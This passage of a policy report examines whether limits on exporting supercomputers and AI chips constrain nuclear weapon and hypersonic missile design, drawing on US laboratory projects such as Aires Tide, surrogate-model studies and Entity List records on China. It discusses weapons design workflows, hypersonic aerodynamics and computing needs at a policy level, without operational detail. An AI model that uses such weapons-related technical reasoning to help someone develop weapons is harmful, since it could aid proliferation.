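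That is a good answer to the suggestion that fast computers were what China lacked to build a W-88, but a weaker one to the committee's argument about a country that has stopped testing, because the American designers of the W-88 could test their work. The physicist Richard Garwin addressed that case in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, arguing that partial design information and computer codes were not enough and that China would have to test such weapons before deploying them. He doubted that even the United States would place much confidence in an untested modern warhead.

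Both sides therefore considered test data very important. They disagreed about tasks for which China had some test data, such as modifying a warhead it had already tested or checking one that had aged. The committee had a plausible argument about these tasks, but it could not say how much computing they required.

### Why the thresholds kept rising

Commercial demand drove the thresholds up. By 1995 a single-processor workstation could match one processor of a late-1980s Cray. Manufacturers replaced their high-end workstations every 18 months to two years, mostly for businesses with no interest in weapons, and each new generation soon reached dealers worldwide. A fixed threshold would eventually have covered ordinary office equipment. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete.

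Clusters added to the problem, because engineers can connect many modest computers so that each works on part of a calculation, and the cluster is no easier to control than the machines in it. Russian, Chinese and Indian laboratories were already building parallel computers out of Western chips. Clusters at first worked poorly for calculations whose parts must constantly exchange results, but better software and connections steadily reduced this weakness. By 1998, buyers could order new and used high-performance computers by mail, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called.

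Some critics thought the government was giving up a real advantage. Stephen Bryen (1999), a former Pentagon official responsible for technology security, told Congress that Commerce was already licensing machines of 36,000 MTOPS or more for China, several times the limit for sales without a licence. A threshold achieves little if officials approve most sales above it. Despite such objections, the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 190,000 in 2002.

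In April 2006, following a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, BIS also replaced MTOPS as its unit of computer performance. MTOPS combined several kinds of arithmetic in a formula suited to the single large machines of around 1990. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only double-precision operations and gives more weight to processors designed to work on long rows of numbers at once. This made it a better match for physics simulation, but it leaves out the low-precision arithmetic in which AI chips are fastest, so BIS needed another measure for them in 2022.

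### The test for AI chips

To apply Goodman and colleagues' reasoning to AI chips, an official would first choose a task in a particular country, such as checking an ageing Chinese warhead. The official would then estimate the least computing power that could do the task usefully and the most that the country could assemble without permission, counting chips it makes, chips it has already bought, smuggled chips, and ordinary processors linked in clusters. A threshold is worth keeping only if the task needs more computing power than the country can assemble and governments can keep out the chips that would make up the difference.

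The estimates have to cover total computing power, because buyers use AI chips by the thousand and can often make up for slower chips by using more of them. They also have to consider how long users can wait for a result. A laboratory with a tenth of the computing power can often run the same calculation for ten times as long, which would be too slow for tracking a missile but may be acceptable for checking a stockpile. Both estimates need regular revision, and Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year.

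Estimates like the Cox committee's can go out of date quickly. Its figure of a million MTOPS is roughly a trillion operations a second, and ordinary server processors are now faster than that. The three-dimensional simulation that the committee feared in 1999 therefore cannot justify a limit on AI chips today. To justify one on these grounds, supporters would have to identify a more demanding task that matters to a weapons programme, and show that China could not do it with the computers it already has.

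## What does AI add to the weapons laboratories of a nuclear-armed state?

China publishes little about how its weapons designers work, so the best public evidence of what AI does for a nuclear laboratory comes from the United States. American laboratories were using machine learning before they had chat models. In 2019 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory set up a programme called Vidya to make design work more efficient and to support decisions about the stockpile. One of its aims was to learn from sparse data, since a laboratory that can no longer run nuclear tests has little data to work with. A short policy page, the Department of Energy's *AI*, credits surrogate models with "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations but gives no figures.

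The laboratories have more recently added a language model that takes instructions in ordinary words and operates the other programs. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that it was running o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on a classified supercomputer called Venado. Los Alamos shares the machine with Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, and listed the ageing of plutonium among the subjects to study. In a Vox report, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Keating (2026) wrote that OpenAI delivered the model's weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that demand was overwhelming and that people came to depend on the model surprisingly fast.

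### From a request to a design

An engineer might need a light, stiff bracket that heats up slowly to hold an instrument inside a flying vehicle. With AI, the work can run as a loop.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model or other generator proposes designs | The requirements, and perhaps earlier designs | Thousands of candidates | The requirements leave something out, or the candidates all resemble what the generator has seen |
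| A surrogate model ranks them | The candidates | A quick estimate of how each would perform | The estimates are poor for unfamiliar designs, so good ones drop out unseen |
| Full simulations check the best | The few top-ranked candidates | A slower, more accurate prediction | The set-up describes the wrong problem, or the physics in the program is wrong |
| Engineers decide | The simulation results | One design to build and test | They see only the survivors, and may trust results that they did not prepare |

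The ranking saves most of the computing. If a full simulation takes an hour, simulating 10,000 candidate brackets would take one computer about 14 months. The engineer could instead simulate 500 of them, train a surrogate on the results, use it to rank the rest in minutes and simulate only the best 50. The 550 simulations would take 550 hours, or about 23 days. Surrogates therefore partly replace hardware, and a laboratory short of chips has more reason to use them than one with the fastest computer in the world.

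Ranking also introduces an error that grows with the number of candidates. The top-ranked of 10,000 candidates is usually a good design whose estimate also happened to be too favourable. If the candidates typically differ from the average by 5 per cent, and the surrogate's errors are about the same size, the top-ranked bracket will look about 27 per cent better than average but really be only about 14 per cent better. A full simulation with correct physics will reveal the overestimate. But if the simulation has a mistake, the loop tends to select designs that benefit from it, and only a physical test will reveal it.

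Language models mainly save labour. Describing an object to a simulation program, choosing the conditions and sorting through the results all take skill and time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Multi-Agent Design Assistant turns a plain-language request into the set-up for a physics simulation. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*, a team from all three weapons laboratories uses it to design targets for fusion experiments. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) introduced a set of AI agents that suggest hypotheses, run simulations and analyse the results. The laboratory has released the software as open source, but the programs and data that the American laboratories connect to such agents are secret.

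### Aires Tide

The NNSA used a loop of this kind to develop Aires Tide, an 11-foot-tall cone that carries instruments in place of a warhead. The laboratories and the armed forces regularly launch copies of weapons without the fissile material to see how they perform in flight. Each test vehicle costs $1 million to $2 million, and the laboratories have to fit into the military's crowded test schedule. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, gives the fullest account of the project. Brandon Williams runs the NNSA, so he has an interest in the project's success.

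Engineers gave the specifications for the vehicle and its payload to a commercial model on the laboratories' classified machines, which are not connected to the internet. The model produced thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, narrowed them down, apparently without a surrogate. The engineers and the model then refined the design over several rounds. People made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.

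In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the work at Sandia, described the model's role. An engineer might ask for a structure that would hold the payload in place without heating up as the vehicle flew through the atmosphere. The model would run the simulation tools, compare the results and offer several options. Turner said that engineers could then think about the design instead of spending "99%" of their time setting up such studies. SIGNAL Media called the model "OpenAI Version 3", which is almost certainly o3. OpenAI had already released a successor when the project began, so a newer model might help a laboratory more.

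Venado ran the language model, and El Capitan ran the physics. Keating put Venado's speed at about 10 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), and Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, told Congress that El Capitan reaches 1.8. The two speeds are not directly comparable, because Venado's is for low-precision arithmetic and El Capitan's is for double precision. The ranking of the world's fastest computers uses double precision. El Capitan is first in that ranking, and Venado was 22nd when Keating wrote.

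In May 2026 Sandia dropped two smaller versions of the vehicle from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over Utah, and recovered one. NNSA (2026) called both flights successful. But a warhead returning from space moves far faster than anything dropped from that height. Sandia flies vehicles to measure the stresses of re-entry because they are hard to reproduce on the ground, according to Sandia Lab News. The drops could show that the design was stable and that its sensors worked, but not that it would survive re-entry.

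The claimed savings vary. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, a process that would normally take about two years. That is about five times faster, but the NNSA announced that the product was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than with traditional manufacturing. Williams wrote of "perhaps a tenfold" saving in the cost of each flight test. These figures may measure different things, and the NNSA did not give the costs behind its ratios.

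It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI. A 3D printer made the sections of the vehicle's body all at once, in less than six days, which would have saved time whoever had designed them. A fair measure of AI's contribution would compare the project with one that used the same printer and simulations but no language model, and the NNSA has not published such a comparison. The five months probably also leave out much of the work of an industry team that, according to Williams, spent most of a year getting the model to run securely on Venado.

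Sandia described Aires Tide as a "concept demonstrator and not for production". Almost all the public detail about it comes from the NNSA, its laboratories or interviews with their staff, and there is little independent comment. The OECD's *AI-Designed Nuclear Test Flight Vehicle Unveiled by Trump Administration* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, raises concern about AI speeding up weapons development. But it adds little to the independent comment, because AI wrote its summary and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

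### From a test vehicle to warheads

Aires Tide was the NNSA's first product from the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data with AI. Much of the work is civilian. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that the mission has a budget of $5 billion and that the 13 projects led by Los Alamos and Sandia include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Anthropic said its own partnership with the mission covers energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity.

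The mission also has openly military aims. Williams wrote that it would improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of challenges for the mission, sets the goal of cutting the development time of conventional and nuclear weapon components "from years to months". Officials want AI to prepare simulations, plan tests and help with certification, the formal judgement that a weapon will work, while experts remain responsible for the most important technical decisions. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, a review of an earlier list by the think tank Institute for Progress, summed up one aim as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons".

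Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Keating that AI might help find a high explosive that is less likely to go off by accident, or make components cheaper and easier to manufacture. These changes would improve an arsenal without making the weapons more powerful.

Even a large saving in design time may shorten a warhead programme only a little. If design took three years of a ten-year programme, doing it instantly would still leave seven. Williams told Congress that the highest priority was to restore production capacity, and asked for $8.8 billion to modernise production and $910 million for simulation and computing. Brad Wallin, who manages Livermore's weapons programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* that after the Cold War the country invested in understanding its weapons and much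 less in making them. He also said that El Capitan, about 20 times faster than Livermore's previous machine, was already having a big impact on design, whereas AI was something "we're just jumping into now". By his account, ordinary simulation had helped the designers more than AI had.

AI might speed up production too. The Department of Energy's first list of challenges for the program, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), proposes a shared digital model of design and manufacturing, so that designers would learn earlier which parts are hard to make. The laboratories now hand designs to the factories slowly and often have to rework them. If AI fixed that, it could save more time than a better search through designs would, but the shared model is still only a plan.

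The NNSA had begun to deliver some weapons faster before it had these tools. It finished the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, almost a year early, before o3 was running on the classified network and before the Genesis Mission existed. A future warhead that arrives ahead of schedule will therefore not prove that AI sped up the work. The agency has also set up a team that aims to demonstrate new weapons within two years and deliver usable ones within another two. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reported that the programme's budget would rise from $305 million to $499 million. If the team succeeds, it will be hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of money and political pressure.

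### What the test data contribute

According to Keating, the American laboratories train AI models on their records of past nuclear tests. But the Department of Energy wrote in February 2026 that much of its archive of experiments and tests was not properly labelled and existed only as notes, printed documents or photographs. One of the Genesis Mission's first tasks was to turn this material into data that a simulation program could use.

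Published work on fusion shows how a laboratory can combine simulations with measurements. The National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fires lasers at a small capsule of fuel, and in December 2022 it produced the first laboratory fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Researchers at the laboratory later reported in the journal *Science* that, days before the shot, an AI model had predicted a more than 70 per cent chance of ignition. They had trained the model on a large set of simulations and corrected it with results from real experiments.

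One correct forecast is weak evidence of accuracy, since a much cruder model could also have been right once. The method is more informative. Most of the training examples came from simulations, and measurements from earlier shots showed where the simulations were wrong. The researchers could then check the forecast within days, but warhead designers cannot check one so directly without a nuclear test.

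The indirect checks that remain are expensive. For 2027 Williams asked Congress for $914 million for fusion research and $1.5 billion for other experiments and assessment, together more than two and a half times the request for computing. A newcomer without such facilities could still train a surrogate on its own simulations, but the surrogate would repeat any errors in those simulations, and the newcomer would have no measurements to reveal them.

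Experienced staff are the other check on AI's output, and AI could make them scarcer. Keating noted that junior scientists used to learn their craft by doing the routine work that AI now does. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the AI office at Los Alamos, said the laboratory would need to be "intentional" about training the next generation. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that designers learn judgement by working beside experienced colleagues, a laboratory that saves time with AI could later have fewer people able to spot a bad result.

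### What other nuclear states could gain

Russia, China, France and Britain also have weapons design software that they have checked against tests, and staff who know how to use it. AI can probably speed up their engineering as well. The gain is most likely in parts that a state can test without a nuclear explosion, such as vehicle bodies, electronics and many materials. This is a large share of the work, since non-nuclear components make up the "overwhelming majority" of a nuclear weapon, as Williams told Congress. For the nuclear part, the gain would depend more on old test data, of which China has far less than the United States.

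Aires Tide gives no estimate of how much computing another country would need. The laboratories used some of their most powerful machines and did not report what a smaller one could have done. They also want more than AI chips. In May 2026 Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reported that Sandia's computing managers were worried about finding chips for double-precision work, because the main manufacturers were designing for AI. Los Alamos will use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips in two supercomputers called Mission and Vision, according to NNSA (2026), and Keating reported that one of them is for weapons research. By some measures these chips are slower than their predecessors at double precision.

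Engineers from three laboratories and a production plant worked on the Aires Tide vehicle. They wrote the requirements, connected the model to simulation programs that the laboratories had spent decades checking, and chose the final design. Williams nevertheless called a machine the vehicle's "principal designer" and made the bolder claim that AI and 3D printing avoid the old constraint of "sparse engineering talent". If that were true, a state with few good engineers could catch up quickly. However, Williams also wrote that nobody could simply tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and expect a useful result. The project is evidence that AI can save time for experts who already have the programs and data, but it did not test what anyone could do without them.

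## What do computing and AI add to hypersonic missile design?

Difficulty obtaining fissile material has delayed most nuclear weapons programmes, but a hypersonic missile doesn't need any. Its engineers have to predict how it will behave in conditions that are hard to calculate and hard to reproduce on the ground. Computing could therefore matter more for these missiles than for a first nuclear weapon.

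There are two main kinds of hypersonic missile. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, then separates and glides to its target. A hypersonic cruise missile uses a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air passing through it faster than sound. Long-range ballistic missile warheads are just as fast, but they follow a fairly predictable path. Hypersonic weapons can turn in flight, and they fly low enough that ground radar detects them only late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025), Russia and China had probably fielded glide vehicles, possibly with nuclear warheads. DefenseScoop (2026), a defence technology news site, reported that the US Army began fielding its first battery, known as Dark Eagle, at the end of 2025.

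### Why the flight is hard to predict

Engineers give these speeds as Mach numbers, or multiples of the speed of sound. A vehicle at Mach 10 pushes the air in front of it into a shock wave, a very thin layer in which pressure and temperature jump. Air molecules absorb some of the energy by vibrating and breaking apart. Otherwise, the temperature there would rise about twentyfold, to nearly 6,000 kelvin, roughly as hot as the surface of the sun. Nearly all the oxygen has split by about 4,000 kelvin, according to *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (Shukla, Redding and colleagues, 2026). A program that leaves out this chemistry puts the shock wave in the wrong place and miscalculates how much heat reaches the vehicle.

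A thin layer of slower air lies next to the vehicle's surface. It may flow smoothly or break up into turbulent eddies, which carry much more heat to the surface. Where it becomes turbulent depends on the vehicle's speed, altitude, shape and surface condition. The heat can also wear the surface away during flight, which changes the vehicle's shape and therefore the flow.

A scramjet adds combustion to these problems. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Scientists Work to Enhance Faster-Than-Sound Jet Engines* repeats a common comparison of scramjet combustion to lighting a match in a hurricane and keeping it lit. The fuel has to mix and burn before the air carries it out of the engine, and the burning and the turbulence affect each other.

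### Simulation, wind tunnels and flight tests

Engineers use three methods together because each one misses something important.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pressure, temperature and speed everywhere around a vehicle, including one that nobody has built | Whether the physics in the program is right |
| Ground test | How real gas flows around a model, or how a piece of heat shield survives | How the whole vehicle copes with all the conditions of a long flight at once |
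| Flight test | Whether the complete vehicle works | Often, why it failed, and how it would behave on a different flight |

Wind tunnels have trouble reproducing the heat of hypersonic flight. Sound travels more slowly in cold gas, so a tunnel can reach a high Mach number by blowing very cold gas at a moderate speed. The shock waves then look much as they would in flight, but the gas carries far less energy. The tunnel whose conditions Shukla and colleagues imitated also uses nitrogen instead of air, so tests there leave out the effects of oxygen. Engineers test heat shields separately in arcjets, which heat gas with an electric arc. *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, a rebuilding.tech essay arguing for more American test capacity, reports that only a handful of arcjet tunnels are in operation.

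In 2014 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, found that no American facility could reproduce the combined forces and heating of flight above Mach 8 at full scale and for the full length of a flight. The Congressional Research Service lists several tunnels that American universities have opened or improved since then, including one at Notre Dame that reaches Mach 10. A new tunnel of this kind helps researchers study airflow, but it does not by itself combine full scale, full heating and a long flight.

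Only a flight test checks everything together, and flights are expensive and scarce. The Pentagon spent about $1.09 billion on testing glide weapons and $221 million on testing hypersonic cruise missiles between the 2021 and 2025 financial years. Its testing office has repeatedly complained that there are too few land and sea corridors for missile flights.

Simulating every eddy would remove much of the guesswork about turbulence, but nobody can do it for a whole vehicle. The simulation needs a grid of points fine enough to capture the smallest eddies, which get smaller relative to the vehicle as its Reynolds number rises. That number is proportional to the vehicle's length, its speed and the density of the air. *Learning 3D Hypersonic Flow with Physics-Enhanced Neural Fields* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Innocenzi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the number of points needed grows roughly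 as the Reynolds number raised to a power between 2.05 and 2.64. At the same speed and air density, a vehicle ten times as long as its wind-tunnel model would therefore need about 110 to 440 times as many points. A finer grid also forces many programs to take shorter time steps, which adds more computation.

Engineers therefore use approximations. The fastest common method calculates only the average effect of the eddies. A slower one, large-eddy simulation, calculates the motion of the large eddies and approximates the small ones. Designers usually use the faster method, which can still take most of a day for one vehicle at one speed and angle.

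### What surrogate models save

Surrogates like the one that ranked brackets in the previous section can also predict airflow.

Shukla and colleagues, including a researcher at the US Army's research laboratory, studied a waverider, a vehicle shaped to ride on its own shock wave. They simulated a known wind-tunnel test shape at 29 angles to the airflow. Each simulation took 20 hours on eight servers with a total of 1,024 ordinary processor cores. A surrogate model trained on the results needed about 0.4 seconds on one processor to predict the forces and heating at a new angle. The team used it to compare 561 angles in under four minutes. Simulating them all on the same eight servers would have taken more than a year.

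At angles left out of its training, the surrogate came within 0.22 per cent of the simulation's figure for the total heat reaching the surface. It was less useful for the hottest spot, which matters because a heat shield can fail at one point. In a companion study of 37 related nose shapes, the surrogate's error in peak heating was about 5.3 per cent, while the best designs differed by only about 4.4 per cent. The surrogate could not reliably rank the designs by peak heating, so Shukla and colleagues did not use peak heating as a design goal. Its error in drag was 1.2 per cent against a spread of 6.7 per cent, so its ranking by drag was meaningful.

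Predicting the air around the waverider was much harder than predicting conditions on its surface. The shock wave moves as the angle changes, and a surrogate tends to blur it by averaging its positions. Even with an added method for tracking the shock, the surrogate's predictions of air density had an error of about 12 per cent.

This work is a long way from a usable weapon. The waverider study covered one shape at one speed in steady flight, and the team did not compare its results with measurements. Neither study modelled how the heat shield would respond. Shukla and colleagues still had to confirm the best designs with full simulations, which they estimated would take a few tens of runs for the waverider instead of 561. They recommended using the surrogate to choose which designs to simulate in full.

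Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, most of them at the company Ratio Labs, studied NASA's Orion capsule, which brings astronauts back to Earth and, like these missiles, flies through the atmosphere at hypersonic speed. Each simulation of the airflow took 130 hours on 128 processor cores. Their trained model predicted the flow in under five seconds on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. They reported this as a speed-up of 93,600 times, but that figure compares a modest amount of ordinary hardware with eight very fast AI chips. On one H100 the prediction took 37 seconds, a speed-up of about 12,600. Neither figure includes the ten simulations, about 1,300 hours of computing, that the team needed to train and check the model. Such a model saves computing time overall only when engineers need many more predictions than training runs.

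The Orion study also tested the model at angles left out of its training. At two angles between its training examples, the error was about 6 per cent for temperature and 12 per cent for the component of the air's velocity that was hardest to predict. When the team left out the highest or lowest angles and tested the model on those, the errors rose to between 11 and 15 per cent for temperature and about 20 per cent for that velocity component, but the error for pressure was only about 4 per cent. The team divided each error by the sum of the true and predicted values, so these percentages are roughly half what the usual measure would give. The surrogate was also trained on simplified simulations, which assumed smooth flow and ignored air chemistry.

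A surrogate fails outside its range because it fits a curve to examples without using the physics behind them. If an engineer trains one only on flights slow enough for oxygen molecules to stay whole, its examples will show the air behind the shock getting rapidly hotter as speed increases. For a much faster flight, the surrogate would probably continue that trend and predict air that is far too hot, because none of its examples include molecules absorbing energy by splitting. Some researchers build physical laws into their surrogates to reduce this problem. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues did so only at the vehicle's surface, where they fixed the air's speed and temperature. This roughly halved the error at the two angles missing from the training data.

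Researchers also use AI to study scramjets. In 2022, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory and NASA developed a neural network that does part of the combustion calculation, and NASA's Robert Baurle said it allowed them to analyse burning fuel "at a much-reduced cost". The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *"Dongfang" Supercomputer Empowers Intelligent Design of Scramjet Engines* (2025) describes an automated way to analyse the large amounts of data from scramjet simulations.

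### The Jetson study

In April 2024 several news outlets reported that Chinese researchers had used an American AI chip to improve a hypersonic weapon. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* described the chip in its headline as powering the weapon, and Shephard Media's *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance* reported that the team had placed it in a hypersonic vehicle. The chip was a Jetson TX2i, a small Nvidia computer module for robots and other machines.

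Wen, Su and colleagues (2024) sped up a conventional physics model of a scramjet's combustion chamber by spreading the work over a graphics processor. They did not use machine learning. Their paper, *One-dimensional modeling of scramjet based on GPU parallel acceleration*, reports a test on an engine controller, with no flight and no engine running.

The model was intended for engine control. Sensors measure conditions at only some points in a scramjet, and a controller that can calculate the rest could adjust the fuel better or detect a fault sooner. The calculation is useful only if it keeps up with the engine, so the team set a limit of 25 milliseconds. The model represented the engine as 500 points along its length. The module's main processor alone took 91 to 162 milliseconds, depending on the Mach number. Sharing the work with the graphics processor cut the time to between 13 and 24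 milliseconds.

With only 70 points, however, the main processor finished in under 4 milliseconds on its own. Only the finer model needed the graphics processor, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether a finer model controls an engine any better. They wrote that researchers would still have to model the engine's air intake and make other corrections before using the method on a vehicle.

The study helps separate computing on board a missile from computing used to design one, which the official argument tends to conflate. An onboard computer has to be small and light, use little power and respond within milliseconds, while a design laboratory can use a computer that fills a hall and takes a week. Wen and colleagues rejected high-performance graphics cards, the chips closest to those the United States restricts, because they are too heavy and use too much power for a missile. The South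 China Morning Post reported that the TX2i cost a few hundred dollars, was widely available online and was not subject to US export controls. A catch-all control could still apply if an exporter knew that a module was going into a missile, but an online seller would rarely know. Limits on the most powerful chips can therefore do little to restrict the guidance and control of hypersonic missiles, which was among the concerns BIS listed in 2023.

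### Materials, factories and guidance

The United States has the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in the world and unrestricted access to AI chips, yet Russia and China fielded hypersonic weapons first. Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (April 2026) still described the country as behind. This suggests that computing is not the main constraint, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the United States spent relatively little on these weapons for years and set itself a harder task.

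Accuracy is the harder task. Most American hypersonic weapons carry conventional warheads, which have to land much closer to their targets than nuclear ones. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects American gliders to need greater accuracy for this reason, and in 2025 it judged that they would be technically harder to develop than nuclear-armed Russian and Chinese gliders. A missile can correct its aim with a seeker, a sensor that finds the target, but the sensor needs a window that survives the heat. Mike White, then the Pentagon's head of hypersonics, said seekers would be easier to fit on cruise missiles than on gliders.

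Manufacturing has caused delays as well. GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026) found that quality and production problems had kept output of the missile shared by the American navy and army well below the goal of 12 a year. The navy planned to pay nearly $50 million for each missile. The first test launch from a ship slipped from 2025 to 2027 because of funding and testing problems. DefenseScoop, covering the same investigation, reported that officials had found contaminated material in the heat-protection coating, and that assembling each missile took far more labour than the planned production rate allowed. Better aerodynamic simulation would not have solved any of these problems, although AI tools might eventually help with assembly and inspection.

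Testing is the constraint on the American air force's hypersonic cruise missile. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reported that the programme had cut its planned flights from seven to five and had "effectively zero margin" left in its schedule. If one flight failed badly, the programme would probably not complete all five in time. Simulation is valuable here because preventing one failed flight saves months.

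Some American hypersonic programmes have not made full use of the design software available to them, and more or faster chips would not change that. GAO found in 2024 that four of the hypersonic efforts it reviewed had not adopted leading practices for digital engineering, which uses virtual models of a product to speed up its design.

### Is computing a better point of control here?

At least eight countries are working on hypersonic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service. The technology has no equivalent of fissile material for governments to control. Makers need heat-resistant materials, rockets, test ranges and skilled engineers, many of which are also needed for ordinary missiles and spaceflight. Computing therefore looks like a more attractive target for export controls.

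Computing is less essential for hypersonic missiles than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because the missiles can be tested. The United States and China have given up nuclear test explosions, but no treaty bans flight tests of hypersonic missiles, so a state with a test range can launch one and use the results to correct its computer programs. Faster computers let it learn more from each flight and perhaps fly less often. A state with slower computers can make up some of the difference with more flight tests.

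Flight tests cost far more than simulations. The United States, Britain and Australia set aside $252 million in 2024 for up to six joint flight-test campaigns, or about $42 million each if all six take place. At an assumed price of five cents for an hour on one processor core, one of Shukla and colleagues' waverider simulations would cost about $1,000 and all 29 about $30,000. Computing on this scale is hard to restrict because it is so cheap for a missile programme. Even if controls raised the price tenfold, it would be a small expense for a government that could afford the flights.

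Goodman and colleagues judge a threshold by whether an important task needs more computing than a country can get without permission. The waverider study needed far less. Eight servers without AI chips could have produced all its training data in 24 days. Covering a whole flight, with every combination of ten angles, ten speeds and ten altitudes, would take 1,000 simulations. A hundred such servers could finish those in about 67 days, which is still a small job for a national laboratory. The AI in the study also reduced the need for hardware, because the finished surrogate predicted surface conditions on a single processor.

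Export controls are more likely to matter for more ambitious calculations, such as large-eddy simulation of a whole vehicle or of the burning fuel in a scramjet. Extra computing power makes these simulations more accurate, and graphics processors suit the work, but the chips do not have to be the newest. Wen and colleagues cite several studies that sped up flow simulations with graphics processors. The largest speedup, 143 times, came from four gaming cards of a model released in 2016. The studies used different programs and probably measured their speedups against different processors, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

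Chip controls could therefore lead a state to use cruder calculations or more flight tests when it develops a demanding new design, particularly a scramjet. They would have less effect on a state's first nuclear weapon. They would also do little to stop a country with rockets, test ranges and experienced engineers from building a glide vehicle. China had probably fielded one by 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

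## What evidence is there that China has used American chips for weapons design?

There is plenty of public evidence that Chinese weapons institutes have asked for American chips, and a fair amount that they have bought them. Much less is known about how they used them, and there is hardly any evidence that the chips gave them anything they could not have gotten otherwise.

| Claim | Record that would support it | What would still be open |
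|---|---|---|
| An institute asked for the chips | A public tender (an invitation to bid for a contract) that names or describes them | Whether anyone supplied them |
| It received them | A completed purchase, or a court record of a sale | What it did with them |
| It used them in weapons work | A paper or internal document describing the calculation and the hardware | Whether other hardware would have done |
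| It gained from them | A comparison of the work with and without the chips | How much the gain mattered to the finished weapon |

An award, which names the winning bidder, is better evidence than a tender but does not prove delivery.

### The official record

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its main allegation about computers in February 2015, when it added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which the Chinese military runs, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List (*Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, 2015). BIS stated as fact that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers at these centres, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, but said only that the machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

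BIS gave no evidence for the belief, though it may have had some. It said in the same notice that the committee in charge of the list reviews classified information when it removes an organisation, and the committee presumably does so when it adds one. But the penalty was mild. BIS said it would consider licence applications for the four organisations case by case, while it would normally refuse them for seven other people and companies in the notice that it accused of supporting a terrorist group. Officials may have been unsure about the nuclear work, or may have wanted to be able to approve harmless sales.

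Later listings added little to the nuclear allegation. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the supercomputer maker Sugon, three related chip companies and a military computing institute in Wuxi. It cited their military ties but did not accuse them of nuclear work. The bureau also found that NUDT had kept buying goods under another name, using four more addresses.

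*Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020) tightened American restrictions on the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which develops and tests China's nuclear weapons. CAEP had been on the Entity List since 1997, but until 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered licences for it case by case. The 2020 rule made refusal the default and added ten organisations linked to CAEP to the list for buying American goods. It also added the Harbin Institute of Technology, which BIS said had tried to use American technology for Chinese missile programmes.

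In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four more supercomputing centres and three chip companies, including Phytium, to its Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2021). BIS accused the seven of supporting China's armed forces, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The "and/or" makes it impossible to tell whether any one of them had worked on nuclear weapons.

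In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security again wrote that the TianHe machines were "believed" to be used for nuclear work, but it stated its broader claim about weapons calculations without that qualifier. It published no explanation for the firmer wording.

More recent official statements have been no more specific. In February 2026 Joshua Rudd, President Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency, told Senator Elizabeth Warren in written answers that China was "aggressively" seeking AI chips to speed up its development of "AI-enhanced weapons". *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons* (Chalfant, 2026), the news site Semafor's report on the answers, quotes no evidence for the claim. "AI-enhanced" could also describe weapons that carry AI on board but were designed without it.

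### Tenders, purchases and a guilty plea

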